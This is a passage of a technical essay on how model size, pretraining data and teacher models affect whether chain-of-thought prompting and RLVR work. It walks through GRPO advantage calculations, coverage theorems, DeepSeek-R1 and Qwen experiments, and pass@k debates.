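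The evidence that small models get worse is weaker than the evidence that they don't improve. The smallest PaLM's drop from 4.9% to 4.1% is about 11 questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. All seven small models fell, which is less likely to be chance, but some of the harm came from models failing to give a usable answer. On a multiple-choice test with five options, the smallest LaMDA dropped from 23.5% to 8.3%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. A better way of extracting answers might have recovered much of that loss, but only to about the level of guessing.

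Other researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from the metric. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to judge arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, it has made only one error by that count, but its answer is off by 7,000. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that jumps on two broad knowledge tests remained when they used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct choice.

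The updated survey also covers work from 2026 in which Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. Around the size where an ability appeared, only some copies learned the task, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. If large models behave the same way, a single training run at each size can put the threshold in the wrong place, and Wei and colleagues had only one run at each size. The survey also includes a study by Sun and Wang, who looked at thousands of models on twelve tests and found gradual changes with size but no sharp transitions. However, their sample mixed many different training recipes, so a sharp threshold within each model family could average out to a gradual curve.

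### Where the threshold lies now

Kurtulush tested three instruction-tuned models from 2024 with and without room to write out steps. On GSM8K, the direct answer had to fit within 32 tokens. HumanEval is a test of writing short Python programs. The scores are percentages:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1 | 91.1 | 74.4 | 45.7 |
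| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 | 73.6 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9 | 93.8 | 62.2 | 85.4 |

The two smaller models have about as many parameters as the smallest PaLM, which solved 4.1% of GSM8K problems with written steps. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 91.1%, far more than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. For school maths, the threshold is therefore now below 7 billion parameters, at least with these recipes.

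The size of the gain may overstate the benefit of writing out steps, because developers now train models to do this unprompted, and a test that forbids it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Their training data may also have included many worked problems like those in GSM8K. That would help explain how a small model got so good at each step, but it would make the score a worse measure of reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

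On HumanEval, written steps lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score by almost 29 points and raised Qwen-2.5-32B's by 23. This looks like the old threshold on a different task, but the smaller model also beat the larger one when both answered directly, so the format of the answers may have affected the scores. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 9 points was too small to be statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. On two multiple-choice tests of mostly factual knowledge, written steps made little difference to any of the models' scores.

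Further training can make a prompting method useful without adding any parameters. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) introduces a prompt that helps a model make random choices with specified probabilities. To do this, the model must find and carry out a suitable procedure. The gains were limited in small models, but consistent in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that had extra training in reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model size needed for chain-of-thought prompting is falling as methods improve and developers tune models for it. Some of these small models learned from a larger model's reasoning.

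A reasoning dataset can also help one model and harm another. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) describes training two Polish models on unusually long reasoning examples. The 8-billion-parameter PLLuM lost some of its earlier abilities, while the 11-billion-parameter Bielik improved by 12.3% and 15.0% on two reasoning tests. The models come from different families and differ little in size, so their earlier training may explain the results better than their parameter counts do.

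Du and colleagues define a threshold by pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at many points during training. On several tests, including GSM8K, scores began to rise once the loss fell below a level that was about the same for all three sizes. A small model can reach a given loss if it trains on enough text. Loss doesn't fully predict a model's abilities either, because the survey by Berti and colleagues cites a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

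Chain-of-thought prompting therefore has no fixed minimum number of parameters. Whether it helps depends on how reliably the model carries out the steps of the task, which depends on its data and training as well as its size. The figure of 100 billion parameters roughly described models available in 2022.

A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. By the same rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP with its 300 billion tokens, and the smallest PaLM model took about 4 × 10²² with 780 billion. Llama-3.1-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but it used more than twice as much training compute. These figures don't establish the minimum, and smaller training runs might now be enough. But in 2019 nobody had trained a language model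 with nearly as much compute as Llama-3.1-8B.

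## Why rewarding correct answers needs a model that sometimes succeeds

RLVR depends on the starting model more directly than chain-of-thought prompting does. It reinforces correct answers the model produces, so a model that never produces one learns nothing from the rewards, however long the training runs.

### One step of training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company's researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of G answers to the same question, and the checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The training software then calculates each answer's advantage, a measure of how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

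Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The software adjusts the parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how much the model can change at once. Lambert explains that GRPO usually needs more answers per question than older methods because it compares each answer only with the others in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question.

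Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it has an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 each have −0.26.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage zero. The advantages are also zero if all 16 are right, because every reward and the mean are 1. (The standard deviation is zero in both cases, but the software typically adds a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) With no better or worse answers to compare, the rewards don't change the model's parameters.

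Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive an exact formula for the update. When k of the G answers are correct, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the average direction that makes the correct answers more probable minus the average direction that makes the wrong answers more probable. For 16 answers, the multiplier is 0 when none are correct, 0.24 when one is, and 0.5, its maximum, when eight are.

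A single success in a group of 16 therefore gets about half the maximum multiplier. Without dividing by the standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO, it would get less than a quarter. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled. But neither method provides a training signal when a group contains no successes.

### How often a group is useful

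If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. A useful group also needs at least one failure, so its probability is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶:

| Chance that one answer is correct (p) | At least one success in 16 | Useful group | Answers sampled per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
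| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 28% | 28% | 58 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 97% | 16 |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 81% | 20 |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | 15% | 108 |

Small improvements in a model can move it a long way up this table. On a problem with ten chained steps, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 90% raises p, given by q^k, from about 0.001 to 0.35.

If p had been 0.001 on every question, about 60% of R1-Zero's training steps, at 512 answers each, would have contained no correct answer. The whole run of 5.3 million answers would still have included about 5,300 correct ones, so training might have slowly begun to work. If p had been one in a billion, the run would probably have produced no correct answers.

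In practice p varies between questions, and the same average can give different shares of useful groups. If p is 2% on every question, 28% of groups are useful. If p is 20% on a tenth of the questions and zero on the rest, the average is still 2%, but only about 10% of groups are useful. A model in the second case might still learn faster, if what it learns on that tenth helps with the other questions.

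Reinforcement learning researchers call this the problem of sparse rewards. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must complete a long sequence of specific actions before scoring. A program that tries random actions almost never scores, so it has nothing to learn from. An untrained language model would have the same difficulty with maths, because it would write random tokens. Pretraining makes a sensible attempt much more likely.

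Useless groups are common even when training works. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on competition maths problems, with eight answers per question, in which 59% of 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late in the run, perhaps partly because the model had learned to answer more of the questions correctly all eight times. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be useless on a collection of about 216,000 maths problems with known success rates.

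Developers can discard these groups. The DAPO variant of GRPO, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Every update then has a training signal, but the developer still pays to generate the discarded answers. At p = 0.001, the developer generates about 1,000 answers for each group kept.

### What can stand in for a better model

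The simplest substitute is to sample more answers. If each answer has probability p of being correct, a developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs 14 answers at p = 0.2, 149 at p = 0.02 and 2,995 at p = 0.001. When p is small, the number of answers needed is roughly proportional to 1/p.

A larger model can produce correct answers more cheaply. A model with ten times as many parameters costs about ten times as much per token. If its answers are the same length and it raises p from 0.001 to 0.02, each correct answer costs half as much. Pretraining the larger model also costs money, so a saving is more likely when that model already exists.

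Easier problems raise p, the model's chance of success, without changing the model. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its ten branches. The model never succeeded, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help. When they replaced half the training problems with smaller networks that had five shorter branches, the model learned to solve the original puzzle with the same algorithm.

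The easier problems had to require the same skill as the full puzzle, though. With networks of only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. With very short branches, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit helped on the full puzzle. The difficulty with this approach is finding problems that are easy enough for the model to solve sometimes but similar enough to the hard ones to teach it something useful.

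Partial rewards can differ within a group even if every answer fails. Lambert describes setups that reward a program in proportion to the number of tests it passes. A program that passes three of ten tests gets a positive advantage if the others in its group pass none. For maths, DeepSeekMath also tests a separate model that scores each reasoning step, so that a token's advantage depends on the scores of the steps that follow.

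Someone has to build that scoring model, and its mistakes become part of what training rewards. A program might also pass three tests by handling those cases specially, yet be no closer to a general solution. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) shows that more frequent rewards can lower the success rate in other kinds of reinforcement learning tasks.

Some methods meant to give partial rewards still need the model to succeed sometimes. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance is zero before and after the step, the score is zero too. When they used stronger models to estimate the chance, about half the steps or more got nonzero scores, but the small model often ended up repeating words or characters.

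### When correct answers reinforce the wrong steps

A model can also succeed fairly often and still learn the wrong thing. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives an example. A model sees a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and writes two more digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1, but it accepts 2, 2 only if the original digit was 1. The best strategy is therefore to write 1, 1 every time, while always writing 2, 2 works half the time.

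Suppose that the untrained model writes 1 with probability p₀ at each position. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds only if the second is also 1, which has probability p₀. If its first digit is 2, its chance of success is (1 − p₀)/2. Training therefore favours 1 only if

p₀ > (1 − p₀)/2, or p₀ > 1/3.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, training ends at 100% accuracy when p₀ is above 1/3 and gets stuck at 50% when it is below. So a model that starts with 33.5% of its answers correct (p₀ = 0.3) doesn't learn the right strategy, while one that starts with 34% (p₀ = 0.4) does.

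They also prove that long solutions can remain manageable. If the correct choice at every step raises the chance of success by at least a fixed proportion, and every incorrect choice lowers it, the number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps. The proof assumes that training only changes how often the model uses skills it already has, and that the developer keeps sampling until a correct answer turns up. The result therefore counts updates but not the samples needed to find correct answers, which could take most of the compute when the model is weak and the problem is long.

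### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability a model already gives to good answers before further training. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with the coefficient

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y.

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to response y, and π*(y | x) is the probability under the ideal trained model, which gets a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. A lower C means better coverage. If the ideal model gives a certain proof a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gives it 0.0005, C is at least 1,000. C is roughly the number of answers you would have to sample from the starting model to find a good one.

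Their main theorem gives a minimum cost for reinforcement learning when coverage is poor. It applies to algorithms that can discover responses only by sampling them, either from the starting model or from adjusted versions of it. The adjustments reweight d fixed features of a response, much as if training changed only the last layer of a neural network. For any algorithm that works reliably on all problems of this type, at least one of two things must be true in the worst case:

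- The number of responses whose rewards it checks is at least an eighth of the number of possible responses, which is hopeless for text of any length.
- It draws a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of C, exp(β²d/2) and exp(1/(2β)), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If β is small and there are enough features, the two exponentials are enormous, so the minimum is C. In the proof, one good response is hidden among many. The algorithm can find it either by searching through exponentially many possible adjustments or by sampling until it appears.

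The theorem is about computation. Foster and colleagues point out that some algorithms need few reward checks even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. They also give an algorithm whose number of reward checks doesn't depend on C, though the number of samples it needs is proportional to C, apart from other factors. This algorithm assumes the same fixed features and that some reweighting of them produces the ideal model.

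The minimum also comes from a problem with a single prompt, so there are no easier questions to learn from. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating on questions the current model gets wrong can require far fewer sampled answers than training on all questions equally. For a target error rate ε, the number of answers is roughly proportional to C + 1/ε with concentrated training and C/ε with equal training. With C = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is 1,100 compared with 100,000, ignoring factors that the two have in common.

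This result assumes that each question has one correct answer, that some model of the chosen type could answer them all correctly, and that the starting model gives the correct chain of reasoning a probability of at least 1/C on every question. Choosing questions well means doing the extra work caused by poor coverage mostly once, at the start, but it doesn't remove that work.

Exploring one step at a time can reduce the computation much further. Suppose the ideal model is twice as likely as the starting model to choose the right token at each of 100 positions. The ratio is 2 for each token but 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, for the whole response. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm's computation can depend on the ratio for each token instead of the whole response, if the algorithm can restart from partly written responses and if reweighting features token by token can produce the ideal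 model. They present this as a proof of concept, and the other factors that determine the computation are large.

### How pretraining improves coverage

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask why predicting the next token should produce a model with good coverage. Their measure, which allows for some missed responses, is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives less than about 1/N of their true probability, for a chosen number N. They prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, where a checker picks the best of N answers drawn from the model.

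Their central theorem assumes that the training examples are independent, that training finds the model that fits them best, and that some model of the chosen type matches the true distribution exactly. Under these assumptions, the missed share stays, with high probability, below a limit that falls as the number of examples grows relative to the richness of the model type (roughly, how many meaningfully different models it includes). Part of the limit also falls as N increases. Unlike the total prediction loss for a response, the limit does not explicitly depend on the response's length.

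Coverage can improve before the loss does, as a simple example shows. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a certain trick. A set of 500 examples will probably not include it, so the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. The model's expected loss is then infinite, although it misses only 0.1% of responses. With 10,000 examples, the trick appears about ten times, and the model's estimate will usually be at least half the true probability.

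But for a problem that requires the trick, the first model has no coverage. A model can therefore miss only a small share on average and still fail completely on the hard problems that a developer most wants to use for reinforcement learning.

Lower loss doesn't guarantee better coverage either. In an experiment on finding paths through networks, Chen and colleagues saw coverage get worse late in training while loss kept improving. They suggest comparing the coverage of a model's saved versions when deciding which one to use for reinforcement learning.

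### Where coverage can come from

None of these theorems sets a minimum number of parameters. Foster and colleagues take the starting model as given, so the same limit on the number of samples applies to a large model and a small one with the same coverage. Each sample from the small model takes less compute.

The theorem in *The Coverage Principle* doesn't determine how large a model should be. It assumes that the model can represent a distribution that matches the data, so it gives no way to work out when a model is too small. A larger network can represent more distributions, which makes this assumption more plausible, but a richer type of model also needs more examples to achieve the same guarantee.

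Training data can matter as much as model size. Chen and colleagues assume that the data already contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability, because pretraining is otherwise unlikely to teach the model to produce them. Adding worked solutions to the data, or fine-tuning on demonstrations, might therefore provide coverage that a larger model trained on ordinary web text would lack. A better training algorithm might also provide such coverage. In a simplified model of pretraining, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage under a standard method can get worse as responses get longer, and that rescaling the updates removes this problem.

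Chen and colleagues prove that coverage is necessary for best-of-N sampling, but they say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning remain unclear. If only the final answer matters, a model can succeed through reasoning that looks nothing like the solutions in the data, so requiring coverage of those solutions may be too strict.

The theory therefore supports part of Lambert's account, in which reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only once models had enough underlying ability. It doesn't show that this ability required the scale of 2024's models. A smaller model from several years earlier, trained on much better data, might have had enough coverage for RLVR to work.

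## Experiments on what the base model must already have

DeepSeek's first trials of reinforcement learning for R1 failed. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes these trials, which used two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion that used only some of them on each token. Neither improved much on AIME, the math competition DeepSeek used to judge progress. Their answers got longer and more repetitive during training, but the extra length didn't make them more accurate. DeepSeek then tried models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and these improved substantially.

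Those failures presumably came before the run on a model of about 30 billion parameters, whose encouraging results persuaded the company to train its largest model this way. A team that could afford only the 7-billion-parameter model would have had good reason to give up.

DeepSeek concludes that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. But the five models differed in more than size. The 32-billion-parameter model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, while the two largest were DeepSeek's own. AIME is also hard enough that a model could improve on easier problems without scoring higher on it.

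In the same paper, a small model did learn when DeepSeek ran about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in maths. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data couldn't have included the output of reasoning models. After training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek gives no score for the base model before training, so the size of the gain is unknown. The extra maths in pretraining is a likely reason that 7 billion parameters were enough here.

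### Do weaker models gain less?

Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, trained and compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, mainly to test reinforcement learning without an answer key. One such method, TTRL, samples several answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct, while another, Intuitor, rewards the model for being confident.

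On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58% to about 74% with TTRL and 72% with Intuitor. Training with the real answers did no better (74%). The 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 23.4% to 20.8% with Intuitor and to zero with TTRL. Its samples often contained no correct answer, so the most common answer was wrong and training reinforced it.

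Training on majority votes is a harsher test of the base model than RLVR. When every answer in a group is wrong, RLVR gives the model nothing to learn from, but a majority vote can reward a wrong answer. The smallest model improved to 33.8% when trained with the real answers. It did almost as well without them (32.8%) when Roy and colleagues started with easy problems, added practice problems written by a language model, and ignored groups in which no two answers agreed.

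These are the results of ordinary RLVR with real answers, in percent of problems solved:

| Qwen2.5 model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 12.1 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's 54-point gain is misleading. Before training, it did much worse than the smallest model on MATH-500 but twice as well on GSM8K, so it was probably not giving its answers in the expected format. Much of its gain must have come from fixing that.

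On MATH-500, the other three support the idea that weaker models gain less if you measure the share of failures that training eliminated, but not if you measure the relative increase in score. Training eliminated 14% of the smallest model's failures, 22% of the 3-billion-parameter model's and 37% of the largest model's. But the smallest model's score rose by 44% of its starting value, compared with 27% for the largest. On AIME, the smallest model gained almost nothing by any sensible measure. Weak models can therefore learn from RLVR, but mostly on problems already within their reach.

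RLVR can work after very little pretraining if the problems are easy. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens. They saved copies along the way and applied RLVR to each until it stopped improving. RLVR raised the GSM8K score of a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%.

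That copy took about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to pretrain, about 13,000 times less than GPT-3. The comparison was fair to the untrained copy, which had eight worked examples in its prompt because it couldn't reliably follow instructions, while the trained copy had none.

However, the 18% depended on a lucky random seed. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), an earlier account of the project, explains that the researchers ran the early copies with four different seeds and reported the best run. Some of the other runs didn't improve on GSM8K at all. A good run and a bad one earned almost identical rewards during training, which suggests that the bad one was learning superficial patterns that didn't carry over to new problems. The results became stable after about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, or 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

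From that point, RLVR alone worked about as well on GSM8K as the standard sequence of fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by RLVR. On MATH, the larger set of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes, it raised scores by 5 to 10 points, but never to the level that fine-tuning on worked solutions achieved.

The researchers compared groups of 5 and 64 sampled answers per question, including on a set of questions that the base model got right at most 8 times in 64. Both group sizes usually ended at about the same accuracy, and the smaller groups often got there with less computation. When a developer has plenty of questions, moving on to the next one can use less computation than sampling a hard one until the model gets a correct answer.

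None of these results gives the compute-equivalent gain from RLVR at different scales. Someone could estimate it from the saved copies by measuring how much more pretraining each one needed to match its RLVR-trained version. But the copies cover only small models, and Bansal and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

### Size, data or a teacher

Bansal and colleagues also tested two ways to improve the results on MATH. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter model on those tokens plus 10 billion more rich in maths and reasoning. The larger model scored higher both before and after RLVR, but it gained no more from RLVR than the original model did. The smaller model, with the extra data, gained substantially more from RLVR and afterwards did as well on MATH as a version fine-tuned on worked solutions.

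The larger model took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to pretrain, and the small one with extra data took about 3.6 × 10²⁰. The extra data did more than the extra size to make RLVR effective, even though it took less compute. This is good evidence that size itself isn't the prerequisite, at least between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

The experiment is weaker evidence that RLVR could have worked this well in 2019. A fifth of the original 50 billion tokens were high-quality maths data, and other language models had written or rewritten most of that. A large company could easily have computed 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2019, but the same text didn't exist. The experiment didn't test whether people could have written something equivalent, which would have been expensive, or whether a model could have learned enough from ordinary textbooks and web pages.

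Comparisons between the Qwen and Llama families also suggest that size is not the main factor. By 2025, Gandhi and colleagues, among others, had noticed that the same reinforcement learning could give quite different results in the two families. Rahman, Shen and colleagues studied this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) by deliberately making the training signal poor, using very few problems, wrong answer keys, or no answer key.

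In one test, they trained each model on just eight maths problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off, while Llama-3.2-3B gained 11 points with twice as many parameters. Llama learned the eight problems much faster, in 55 steps instead of 170, but that did it less good on new ones. The two models had taken about the same compute to pretrain, roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, because Qwen had seen twice as many tokens. (This leaves out the larger models that Meta used to help train Llama.)

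The comparison is flawed because the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model hadn't, so some of Qwen's 32-point gain may have come from learning to present its answers properly, as probably happened in Roy and colleagues' tests. But Qwen also gained more on hard science questions, 7 points to Llama's 4, and a Qwen model with extra maths pretraining gained 10.5.

Wrong training answers also affected the model families differently. Qwen models still improved at maths and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama did noticeably worse at 50%. On maths, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests it was memorising the answers.

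Coverage, meaning that a model is sometimes right, can't easily explain these differences. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that a model had solved at least once and at most 15 times in 16 attempts, so each model started with problems it could learn from. They propose that the differences depend on whether a model's reasoning supports its answers. Llama more often reached correct maths answers through steps that didn't justify them, as judged by another language model. Rewarding such an answer also reinforces the wrong steps that led to it.

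To test this explanation, they tried to repair the Llama base model before reinforcement learning. They trained it on 52 billion more tokens of maths text, then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 problems with long written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the repaired model even when it had only eight problems, when 70% of the answers were wrong, or when a majority vote replaced the answer key. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning mostly failed, even after the extra maths text. Fine-tuning on the reasoning without the extra maths text helped only modestly, but not when most of the answers were wrong.

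The extra maths text took about 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of Llama's original pretraining, and the repair added no parameters. But the written reasoning came from a collection made with DeepSeek-R1. The repair took so little compute because someone had already paid to train a much larger model that could reason.

DeepSeek's own comparison shows how much such a teacher is worth. The company trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science. It separately fine-tuned the same base model, and several smaller ones, on examples from R1. These are the scores in percent:

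| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distillation from R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation from R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distillation from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained with a teacher beat the directly trained model more than four times its size. The teacher wasn't its only advantage, because it started from a version of Qwen with extra maths pretraining. But the two 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base model, and the distilled one still scored almost 26 points higher on AIME.

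A method's success on a 7-billion-parameter model therefore helps show how small a starting model can be if the model learned from its own attempts, as Qwen2-Math-7B did, but provides little evidence of this if the model copied R1.

Even R1 may have had some help from other models. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in its base model's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it hadn't deliberately added synthetic data. It also says that the maths and programming text exposed the base model to a lot of written reasoning, which helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. A base model with the same architecture and compute, but trained on the 2019 web, might have been a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

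Qwen2-Math-7B is the clearest case, because no reasoning model could have contributed to its training data. Ordinary language models could have contributed, though, and by 2024 they were good enough at maths to write useful training material. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed minimum model size than against a dependence on earlier spending.

### Adding ability or drawing it out

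Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at producing solutions it could already find. If it teaches a model to solve new problems, more reinforcement learning might make up for less pretraining. Otherwise, a weak base model limits the result however long the training lasts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RLVR models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. They saw this in several model families and on maths, programming and visual problems.

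In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 difficult maths problems and kept 821 others for testing. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
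| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's single-attempt accuracy on new problems but barely changed the share it could solve in 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by only 3 points and lowered the share solved in 256 attempts by more than 4 points.

Training can make a model better with one attempt at a problem but worse with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. With 256 attempts per problem, it has a 99% chance of solving each one. Training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate rises from 2% to 30% with one attempt but falls from 99% to 50% with 256.

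Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR doesn't create fundamentally new reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On the only two problems they checked, the base model also gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers.

By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 did better than its base model at every k tested. This makes sense because a teacher model's outputs can include solutions that the student would almost never have produced itself.

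With 1,024 attempts at each problem, a model can get some answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. They also got similar results in programming, where a lucky guess will rarely pass all the tests. Luck therefore can't explain the whole pattern, although six problems is a small sample.

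Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter measure up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

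But training made little difference by this measure on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, where the base model soon found valid solutions anyway. It made no difference on a set that included a lot of physics. A language model with only 8 billion parameters judged the solutions. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and read some of its hardest decisions themselves, but it could still favour the tidier writing of a trained model.

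They also give a mathematical reason why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that a model reasons correctly with probability p. Correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β. In a large group of samples, the average advantage of a correctly reasoned response is then

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For faulty reasoning it is −p(α − β) / σ. If p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these come to about 1.46 and −0.36, so training favours the correct reasoning even though the checker looks only at answers. If faulty reasoning leads to right answers just as often, both are zero.

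This argument explains how RLVR can make good reasoning more common, but not how it could produce a kind of reasoning that the model never samples. If p is zero, RLVR has no correctly reasoned responses to reinforce. The argument is therefore compatible with a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim, in which the base model can already produce the parts of good solutions but rarely combines them without mistakes.

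Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on worked solutions causes the narrowing. When they applied RLVR directly to a base model, its GSM8K scores rose with both one attempt and 32. When they fine-tuned the model first, RLVR raised the score with one attempt but slightly lowered it with 32. This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues found narrowing in maths models that also went straight from pretraining to RLVR. Their base models were much stronger, though, and often overtook the trained ones only beyond 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues used an early checkpoint of a small model, which had more room to improve.

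Longer or broader training might also matter. Wen and colleagues cite one study that found new reasoning patterns after prolonged reinforcement learning and another in which the trained model kept its advantage up to 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result.

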